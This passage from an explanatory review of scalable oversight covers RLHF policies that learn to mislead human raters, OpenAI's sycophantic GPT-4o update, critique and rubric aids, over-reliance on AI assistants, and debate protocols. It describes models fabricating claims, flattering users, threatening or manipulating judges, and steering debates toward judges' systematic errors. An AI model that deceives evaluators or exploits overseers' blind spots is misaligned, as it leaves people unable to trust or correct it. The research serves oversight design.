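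The point about raters is reasonable, because raters often lack the information they need. But the study's own raters could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't. The judges in the earlier debate experiments that inspired the design also lacked the passage, but they had help, including a tool that verified quotations. The reply is weaker still for the policy, because no developer who wants correct answers about a document would hide nine tenths of it from the model, whatever the software does by default.

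Which situation the experiment represents matters more than whether the result is called "intended". Situations differ in whether the policy can find the right answer and whether the reward can distinguish it from wrong answers. The two teams' experiments together cover all four combinations, at least roughly.

| | Reward can recognise a correct answer | Reward mostly can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can find the answer** | QuALITY with full passages: accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | APPS with two easy tests: approval rose, correctness barely changed |
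| **Policy mostly can't** | QuALITY with cut passages, rewarded by the gold label: correctness rose, false positives rose much less | QuALITY with cut passages and the flawed reward models: approval rose, correctness barely changed |

In the original QuALITY experiments, neither the policy nor its judge can know the answer, so training can only make the policy's argument more convincing. The same situation arises in practice, for instance when a user asks about something no model could know and the honest response is to admit that, but it doesn't represent RLHF in general.

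Chance-level comparisons such as Proof A against Proof B belong in the top right, because a strong model could write a valid proof but the rater can't tell that it is valid. The closest evidence on this case comes from APPS, but that experiment used the shortened prompts and a reward based on two tests instead of human choices. Neither team tried a cleaner experiment, which would give the policy the full passage, withhold it from the reward model, and then ask people to judge the answers. Correct answers might be the easiest convincing answers to produce, in which case accuracy would rise even though nobody was checking it.

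None of the reward signals came from comparisons known to be at chance, either. Chatbot Arena users vote on many kinds of ordinary questions, and the raters behind the task-specific reward had no time limit. The study is therefore about what happens once a reward no longer tracks correctness, and it can't show that raters' guesses on hard items caused the problem.

The human result holds up against the critique, and I think it is the more important half of the paper. The policies were trained against a reward model or a pair of tests, not against the people who later judged them, yet those people approved many more wrong answers. A persuasive style that worked on a crude automated judge also worked on people who were trying hard and had money at stake. The critique does defeat the claim that a standard pipeline produces this effect, and it rules out using the 24-point rise in false positives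 on QuALITY as an estimate for commercial models.

"Mislead" also shouldn't suggest that the policy had the right answer and hid it. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF policy, the probe did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues concluded that unintended sophistry may differ in kind from deliberate sophistry. A simpler explanation is that the policy was guessing, so there was no hidden knowledge for the probe to find.

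### Later experiments

Two later papers have results consistent with the original's, though neither repeats its human study. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how RLHF affects four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). After training, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%, and all four kinds of misleading language became more common on the Marketplace benchmark. This pattern is expected if responses can satisfy evaluators without being honest, but a satisfied evaluator hasn't necessarily believed anything false.

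*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded two small models only for changing the beliefs of a simulated listener, with no reward for correctness. Against a stubborn listener, the larger model's average effect on belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86. In games based on Old Bailey court cases, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six within 100 training steps.

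The experiment's stated goal was persuasion and no humans took part, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF goes wrong. Its comparison between listeners is more relevant. By the end of training, models used false information at a rate of 0.73 against a neutral listener and nearly 1.0 against the stubborn one. Telling raters to be harder to convince may therefore backfire if they still can't check the facts, because invented evidence can convince a sceptic.

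### Paid raters and ordinary users

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that this incentive has already led production systems to do so. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from the judgments of paid annotators.

The distinction between paid raters and users has some merit. A paid rater follows instructions, usually judges an answer to someone else's question, and can be tested on items with gold labels. A user who clicks a thumbs-up reports only that they liked the answer, perhaps because it flattered them. But the distinction is less clear in this dispute, because the general reward model in the original experiment was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which come from users.

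The clearest production case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had begun to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

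The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. If the assessment is right, something in the older mix of rewards was penalising flattery, so the case is evidence for the ordinary reward signal as much as against user feedback.

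OpenAI's checks before launch missed the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the new model with the old one, and the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. These reflect much the same sort of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

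Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the model. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

Unlike a rater judging Proof B, GPT-4o's users weren't at chance. By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Flattery is fairly easy to recognise if you look for it, and many users presumably recognised it and enjoyed it anyway. The GPT-4o case is strong evidence that optimising for approval can make a deployed model behave in ways its developer doesn't want. It is weaker evidence about errors that people can't see, which wouldn't have produced complaints over a weekend.

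## Helping raters with critiques, rubrics and AI assistants

A rater who can't see what is wrong with Proof B might see it if someone points at the line n = 3m and asks where it came from. Researchers have tried to give raters this kind of help, usually with another AI model. The help can locate an error, split the judgment into parts the rater can check, or supply knowledge the rater lacks. Any of these can make a chance-level comparison informative, but they can also lead raters into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone.

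| Help | What the rater sees | What researchers usually measure | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Comments on specific parts of a response | How many flaws raters find | The rater accepts an invented flaw |
| Rubric | A list of yes-or-no criteria | Accuracy with different rubrics | The list leaves out the criterion that matters |
| Assistant | Evidence, reasoning or a verdict | Accuracy with and without the assistant | The rater adopts a wrong verdict |

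A critique can help a rater a lot by locating the error. Suppose Proof A has ten sound steps, Proof B has nine sound steps and one bad one, and a rater judges any single step correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. If she checks all twenty steps and picks the proof with fewer rejected steps, tossing a coin for ties, she picks Proof A only about 72% of the time, because she wrongly rejects an average of about one sound step in each proof. If a critique points her to the bad step and she judges only that step, she is right 90% of the time. But if she can only guess whether that step is sound, she is right only 50% of the time.

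Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make a similar point about reviews in general. Each extra check raises the chance of rejecting a true claim as well as a false one. They also describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

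### Critiques that point to errors

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to list the flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. Some labelers worked alone, while others also saw up to eight model-written critiques. Labelers who saw critiques reported about 50% more flaws.

That could just mean they accepted whatever the model suggested. To check, the researchers had other labelers write summaries with a hidden flaw and record what it was. Labelers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without (each ±5 points). This is good evidence that critiques help people find real errors, though labelers with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

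The critiques also led labelers to report more invalid flaws. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of reported flaws valid when labelers had critiques and 73% when they didn't, which Saunders and colleagues describe as no appreciable decrease. But labelers with critiques reported more flaws, so by these figures the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Finding flaws is also a different task from choosing the better of two responses. The team first tried critiques on comparisons, using the combined verdict of five unaided people as the gold label. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, but the gain from model-written critiques was within the noise. The team abandoned the setup because it took too much labeling. The gold label was also unsuitable for the hardest items, because if all five unaided people miss a flaw,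 a rater who notices it thanks to a critique will count as wrong.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT to critique computer code. To create a set of known errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around 50 minutes per program, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese's team thinks the main reason was that contractors working alone wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. So people could have found some of these errors without help.

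The critic also invented far more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. When contractors started from the critic's comments and could edit or delete them, they wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented or trivial problems than the critic alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than the critic's, though. Longer critiques contained more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers built a search method that lets a developer choose the balance between the two, but they don't know which balance produces the best training data.

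They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, contractors who read its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" responses that poorly only 6% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only responses the critic had flagged. There were also no gold labels, so some contractors may have lowered ratings because of problems that didn't exist.

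McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the assisted labels, which would have been expensive. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which could make RLHF worse. For example, if a critic complains about missing error handling in every program, raters will start to penalise it together, and the reward model will learn to reward error handling whether or not the program needs it. There is little evidence from deployed models either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI lab using protocols for scalable oversight in production. (Scalable oversight is the field that studies how people can supervise models that may be better than they are at the task.)

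If raters can't judge a critique, one option is to give them a critique of that critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the RLHF experiment) tested this with 32 graduates and exam questions too hard for most of them. The participants answered some questions alone, some after reading two AI answers, and some after also reading one or two rounds of AI critiques. On mathematics questions with the larger of two models, their accuracy was 44% alone, 69% with the answers, 70% with one round of critiques and 66% with two.

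Most of the gain therefore came from seeing the model's answers, and the model got 63% right by itself. With only 64 questions, the difference between 69% and 70% is one question, and the later drop is three. Critiques helped more on an English test with the smaller model, where accuracy rose from 59% to 67%, but that is only five questions. The study is weak evidence for critiques of critiques, and it can't show that adding more levels keeps making the rater's job easier.

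### Rubrics that split up the judgment

A rubric breaks "which response is better?" into smaller questions. For Proof B, a good one would be "Does the proof assume what it is supposed to prove?" A rater who might never think of that question could still answer it. "Are the equations correct?" would not help her reject Proof B, though it sounds just as sensible.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much this choice matters. They collected 1,147 difficult comparisons. In many of them, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Two annotators drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on.

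In a small study, two human annotators judged 100 of these comparisons. They were right 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. On the same comparisons, Gemini was right 83% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 54% with the Gemini-written ones.

One prompt asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the response to admit this and say which cases it covered. The model's rubric treated the request as achievable and required particular software libraries. It therefore favored a response that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that was honest about its limits. Rubrics generated by five automatic methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics.

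Nobody judged the 100 comparisons without a rubric, so the fall from 92% towards chance doesn't show whether the model's poor rubrics made people less accurate than they would have been unaided. The rubrics did harm if the annotators would have scored 75% on their own, but helped a little if they would have scored 50%. Over the full benchmark, one Gemini model scored 56.4% without a rubric, 58.0% with its own and 85.3% with the human ones, so for that model a poor rubric was slightly better than none.

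The human study shows that the rubric can largely decide the verdict, even when the raters are capable of judging the responses well. Raters who faithfully follow a rubric with the wrong criteria will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will hide the problem.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

To test whether help works on questions too hard for the raters, researchers need someone who knows the answers. They can have non-experts do the rating and experts supply the gold labels. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

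*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early demonstration. Non-experts answered questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and QuALITY, the reading test later used in the RLHF experiment. According to McAleese and colleagues' summary, people working with a model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. Participants who only copied the assistant would have matched its score, so they must have contributed something of their own.

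*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review which found that people working with AI frequently do worse than one of the two would alone. The usual obstacle is over-reliance, where people trust the assistant even when it is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would remove the benefit of having a human involved.

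### When the label becomes the assistant's

Suppose raters are guessing on a set of comparisons, and a developer gives them an assistant that is right 60% of the time. Each rater follows the assistant on 80% of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest, so she picks the assistant's choice 90% of the time. Agreement between two raters rises from 50% to 82%, but accuracy rises only from 50% to 58%.

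The labels are now slightly noisy copies of the assistant's verdicts, and the developer could have gotten 60% accuracy by asking the assistant directly. If the reward model can predict which response the assistant prefers, it will give that response a margin of 2.20, the same as for an easy comparison that raters get right 90% of the time.

Researchers can test for over-reliance by measuring raters' accuracy separately on items where the assistant is right and items where it is wrong. In this example, raters are 90% accurate when the assistant is right and 10% accurate when it is wrong. Researchers also need to compare both figures with the accuracy of unaided raters on the same items, since questions the assistant gets wrong may also be harder for people.

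Jain's team at Google DeepMind ran this test with people recruited online, who judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. The team used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the gold label. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while individual raters averaged 75.1%.

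The team focused on the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident, where its accuracy was only 60.5%. Nine groups of raters each saw a different selection of its output, and a tenth group had no help from the assistant. All ten groups could search the web. The table shows two of the nine kinds of help. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall |
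|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The fullest help raised raters' overall accuracy slightly, but not significantly. When the assistant was wrong, this help lowered their accuracy from fairly good to slightly worse than chance. Search results and quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They improved accuracy where the assistant was right without reducing it where the assistant was wrong.

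Nine kinds of help were tested, so one p-value of 0.023 is weaker evidence than it looks. In a follow-up, 264 people using search results and quotations reached 75.1% on the same sentences. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so practice may explain some of that result. The evidence that showing the full output did harm is much stronger (p < 0.001).

Raters over-relied on the assistant despite several notices that it could be misleading. In a separate experiment, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but this didn't reduce over-reliance. The bonus did raise unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. So people could do better on these sentences when they tried harder, but the assistant's explanation still misled them.

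Help can also stop being useful. By a later round, the pool of raters was more practised, and unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the full output with a confidence score made raters significantly less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant only once could keep using it after it has started to make labels worse.

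Jain and colleagues also combined the two sources of labels, using the assistant's label where its confidence was high and the raters' majority vote on the 280 uncertain sentences. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the assistant alone to 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. They chose the confidence cutoff on the same data, and practised raters later reached 90.3% without help, so the quotations may have helped less than the two-point difference suggests.

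These raters weren't at chance to begin with, and they were checking single facts rather than comparing responses. A quotation can show when a battle took place, but it is less likely to show whether a new proof is valid. The closest equivalent for proofs may be the questioning that helped Selden and Selden's students without telling them whether the proofs were valid.

### Getting advisers to settle their disagreement

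Another approach gives the rater two AI advisers that disagree and asks the advisers to work out why. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each adviser reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. After at most five rounds, a judge reads the discussion and decides. The method is meant to help a judge who can't follow two long arguments but can check one disputed step.

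The judges were models, not people. The main experiment used two fairly weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where exactly one adviser had started with the right answer. The judges' average accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 49.2% when the advisers had to keep defending their original answers, as in a debate. Judges who read two separate arguments with no discussion scored 57.0%, and judges with no advice scored 19.6%.

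But the judges rarely had a disputed step to check. The advisers agreed in 607 of 619 recorded cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the advisers settled on the correct answer. The better adviser in each pair averaged 64.6% alone, so a judge who knew which adviser was better could have scored higher by ignoring the discussion and accepting that adviser's original answer.

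Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both advisers settle on a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 63.6% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam correctly before discussing them with GPT-4o, but judges who read the discussions were right only about 38% of the time. The method also lost its advantage over debate when the judge was stronger.

A human judge might resist a confident consensus better than these models did, but nobody has tested that here. In this experiment, the over-reliance test would show almost 100% accuracy when the advisers agreed on the right answer and almost 0% when they agreed on the wrong one.

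## Debate with human judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit. A human then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, which keeps them opposed, whereas two advisers who try to settle their disagreement can agree on a wrong answer. The agents learn through self-play.

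With the two proofs, one debater would argue for Proof A and the other for Proof B. Proof A's debater can object that the line n = 3m in Proof B assumes the conclusion, and Proof B's debater then has to justify it. A critique could raise the same objection, but a debate also lets the other side reply. Suppose Proof B's debater claims that the square of 3k + 2 could be a multiple of 3. A rater who saw only that criticism of Proof A might believe it. In a debate, Proof A's debater can reply that (3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, which the rater can check with school algebra.

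Debate could also let people judge arguments far too long to read. Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those rests on ten more, and this continues for six levels. Checking everything means judging a million statements at the bottom. In a debate, the opponent attacks one subclaim at each level, so the debate ends at a single statement, and the judge decides only that one. If the original claim is false, at least one subclaim at each level must be false, and a perfect opponent will always attack a false one. Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory, in which perfect debaters let a judge with little time settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took.

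Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a lie. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this the central assumption of debate. It asks whether the assumption holds for statements that people can't easily check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds the possibility that a debater bribes or threatens the judge. A threat can work even if the debater can't carry it out, as long as the judge believes it.

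### Errors that neither debater can find

A real opponent may miss the false subclaim that a perfect one would always find. In 2020, researchers described how a dishonest debater could exploit this by building an argument that must contain an error but is so large and tangled that nobody can find it. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains none. The honest opponent can run a standard test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take far too long. So the opponent knows that some range contains a factor but not which one. If it has to attack a single range, it will almost certainly pick one where the claim is true,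 and lose. The dishonest debater can use this strategy without knowing the factors. In this example the opponent could cite the test instead, but many false claims have no such test.

Prover–estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, removes the need to name the false subclaim. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator could give every range a small chance of containing a factor. A prover who doesn't know where the factors are has no good way to argue against those probabilities, so the dishonest side no longer benefits from both sides' ignorance.

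This works only for stable arguments, where small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 steps to be right. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 37% chance, but at 99.9% per step it has a 90% chance. The estimator would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, so the guarantee doesn't cover arguments like this.

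The protocol also addresses only what the debaters don't know. It still relies on the human to answer the final question correctly.

### Experiments with a hidden text

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. Parrish and colleagues published two in 2022, using QuALITY, the reading test from the RLHF experiment. Short debates didn't make judges more accurate, whether each side had one turn or two, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

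Results improved once researchers let the debaters read a text and hid it from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about a story, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one adviser argues unopposed for an assigned answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and also found that debate helped. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 judgments across debate and consultancy, an accuracy of 83%.

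The judges' mistakes show why an opponent helped. In 52% of the consultancy errors that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues explain that when a consultant offers no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. An opposing debater can quote any that exists. Most of the remaining errors in Khan's debates occurred because the debater with the correct answer argued poorly, usually by choosing bad quotations.

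But a hidden text is unusually easy for debate to overcome. The judge can understand the decisive sentence and only needs to see it, so one quotation can be enough. A rater comparing Proof A and Proof B has already seen every line of both, so quoting n = 3m to her helps only if she can recognise what is wrong with it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate without hidden texts, using models as judges. Debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly. They also read 12 debates about logic problems that their strongest judge had judged incorrectly, and attributed 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this.

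Hidden texts resemble some real oversight problems. A rater with ten minutes to review a large program cannot read most of the code, so a debater who points to the right function could help a great deal. The experiments are good evidence about items that are hard because there is too much to read, but not about items that are hard to understand.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which people lacked expertise rather than access to a text. The 192 participants answered two-option questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with access to GPT-3.5. Half also saw the model's arguments for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. Anyone who always accepted the model's own answer would have scored 75%. The two arguments didn't respond to each other, so the test provides little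 evidence about longer debates.

### Unfamiliar facts and mistaken beliefs

Carro's team ran the largest of these human experiments, with 507 participants and no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. One pair is about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market, while the false one is that the US government funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

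Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, in at most 100 words per round. Each participant judged only one debate, picking a statement before and after reading it. In the consultancy condition, participants could question a single adviser, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The counts in the table come from the published percentages.

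| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy left people slightly less accurate but much more confident.

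The starting figure of 41.3% reflects how Carro and colleagues chose the sample and wrote the statements, so it doesn't mean that the public does worse than chance on such questions. They first asked everyone about the topic in general, for instance whether humans have built supersonic aircraft, and then balanced the sample so that about half of the participants held the true general belief and half the false one. They also wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief. Participants with the false belief therefore started at 20.0%, and those with the true belief at 61.7%.

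Starting below chance makes improvement easier. If a debate merely confused people into guessing, accuracy would rise from 41.3% to 50%, and the final 57.6% is less than two standard errors above 50%. But the switches suggest that debate did more than confuse people. Of the 92 participants, 54 started out wrong, so if switching were unrelated to the truth, 13 or 14 of the 23 switches should have been to the right answer, but 19 were. For consultancy, the same calculation predicts about 17 switches to the right answer, and there were 16.

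For training, whether accuracy is above or below 50% matters more than how much the debate improved it. Labels that are right 57.6% of the time give the true statement a small positive margin of ln(0.576/0.424) = 0.31. Labels from before the debate would have given the false statement a margin of 0.35.

Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after, which isn't a significant gain. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores as a sign that the benefit transfers to related questions. But with so few participants, the difference between the two kinds of debate condition could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against transfer.

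The researchers wrote the statements without having domain experts check them, and most depend on a single fact. Debaters can tell a participant about Concorde in one sentence, but explaining why a research-level proof fails may take much longer.

### Model judges in the same debates

Carro's team also showed the debates to weaker models, with mixed results. The table gives accuracy for models that received no instructions about what to believe.

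| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's fall were significant. Most of the models had already learned the facts, so debate could add little and could still lead them to change a correct answer. Even before seeing a debate, every model in the table was much more accurate than the human participants, though Gemma fell behind them afterwards. A developer who wanted accurate labels for these questions could have used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of human judges. Debate is meant for questions that have no such trusted source, and these questions simulate that situation only for humans.

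The researchers instructed some model judges to act as if they held a false general belief. Among these judges, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to abandon it if the debate gave them good reason. A judge that stayed wrong may have been playing its part rather than failing to learn.

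### Rhetoric inside a debate

In Carro's experiment, neither debater had special instructions to manipulate the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one debater has them. In the debates they generated about four detective stories, one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence and couldn't invent facts. The judges were 369 people who hadn't read the stories and earned a bonus for a correct verdict.

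In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques:

- Anchoring, which gives early information an undue influence on later judgments.
- Fallacies, such as false dilemmas and straw men.
- Technical or legal jargon that adds no substance.
- Extra length.

Liu and colleagues gave the technique sometimes to the side with the truth and sometimes to the other. On average, it moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was significant on its own, because each rested on only a fraction of the participants. The study found no evidence that one technique worked better than another.

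Before showing the debates to people, the researchers tested them on six models. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore measures the effect on people of rhetoric that had already worked on a model, not how well such rhetoric works in general. The result is still relevant to training, since a policy that learns from a judge's verdicts also keeps whatever worked on the judge.

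A more serious problem is that the opponent couldn't respond to the manipulation. The researchers generated an ordinary debate, then rewrote only one side's arguments. If a rewritten argument contained a straw man, the opponent's rebuttal still addressed the original argument. Debate relies on opponents being able to object, so the effect might be smaller in a real debate.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a manipulative technique. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This is some evidence that an opponent who pointed out the technique would help judges resist it, because more of them might notice it. But people may also have noticed the manipulation more easily when they already disagreed with the conclusion.

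Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to a substantial effect of speaking order. But the truthful side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the two pairs of stories may have differed in difficulty. If order does explain the gap, the first speaker won 63% of the time in one pair and 59% in the other.

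Assuming the two groups were equally large, those figures also imply that the side with the truth won about 52% of the debates, while the side with the rhetoric won about 58%. The researchers had chosen the innocent suspects whom readers found most suspicious, which put the truth at a disadvantage. Even so, the judges performed close to chance, and hearing both sides didn't stop an irrelevant feature from swaying their verdicts.

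A developer can cancel the effect of speaking order by showing each debate in both orders, as Carro's team did. Rhetoric is harder to control because the debaters choose it. If both sides learn to use it equally well, its effects should mostly cancel, which may be why more persuasive debaters helped in Khan's experiment. The effects won't cancel if some techniques work better for lies, for example because an invented explanation can be simpler than the true one.

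### Steering the debate towards the judge's mistakes

Besides using rhetoric, a debater can exploit a judge by looking for questions that the judge will reliably get wrong. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that judges' systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. A recursive debate breaks a claim into smaller and smaller subclaims, as in the million-statement example.

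Suppose people misjudge 1% of the statements at the bottom of that argument. If the errors are random, a developer can ask five people about the final statement and take the majority answer, which will be wrong only about once in 100,000 debates. If people share the errors, five of them will give the same wrong answer as one. Everybody will then misjudge the same 10,000 or so statements, and a dishonest debater only needs to steer the debate to one that supports its case. A judge who is 99% accurate on average across the statements could therefore be wrong in most debates.

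The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats this difference between ordinary questions and the ones debaters select as a central difficulty. It suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human's answers on a small share, ε, of questions. The defender can then win only with an argument that survives even if the human is wrong on any set of questions that size. In the post's example, a claim that depends on a single statement would fail, while one with several independent lines of support might survive.

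But the developer has to decide which set of questions ε is measured over. If it is the questions people normally face, trained debaters might steer the debate toward strange questions that all fall within the tolerated 1%. If it is the questions that come up in debates, the developer has to assume that people are usually right about those, which is what is in doubt.

A commenter on the post also objected that the attacker could overrule exactly the answers that matter for the claim, since those may be a tiny share of all questions. The commenter then asked how to measure ε without gold labels. One reply proposed raising ε until the debates stop making progress, then lowering it slightly. That would produce a working system, but it sets the tolerance by convenience rather than by how often people are wrong.

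### Juries and voting

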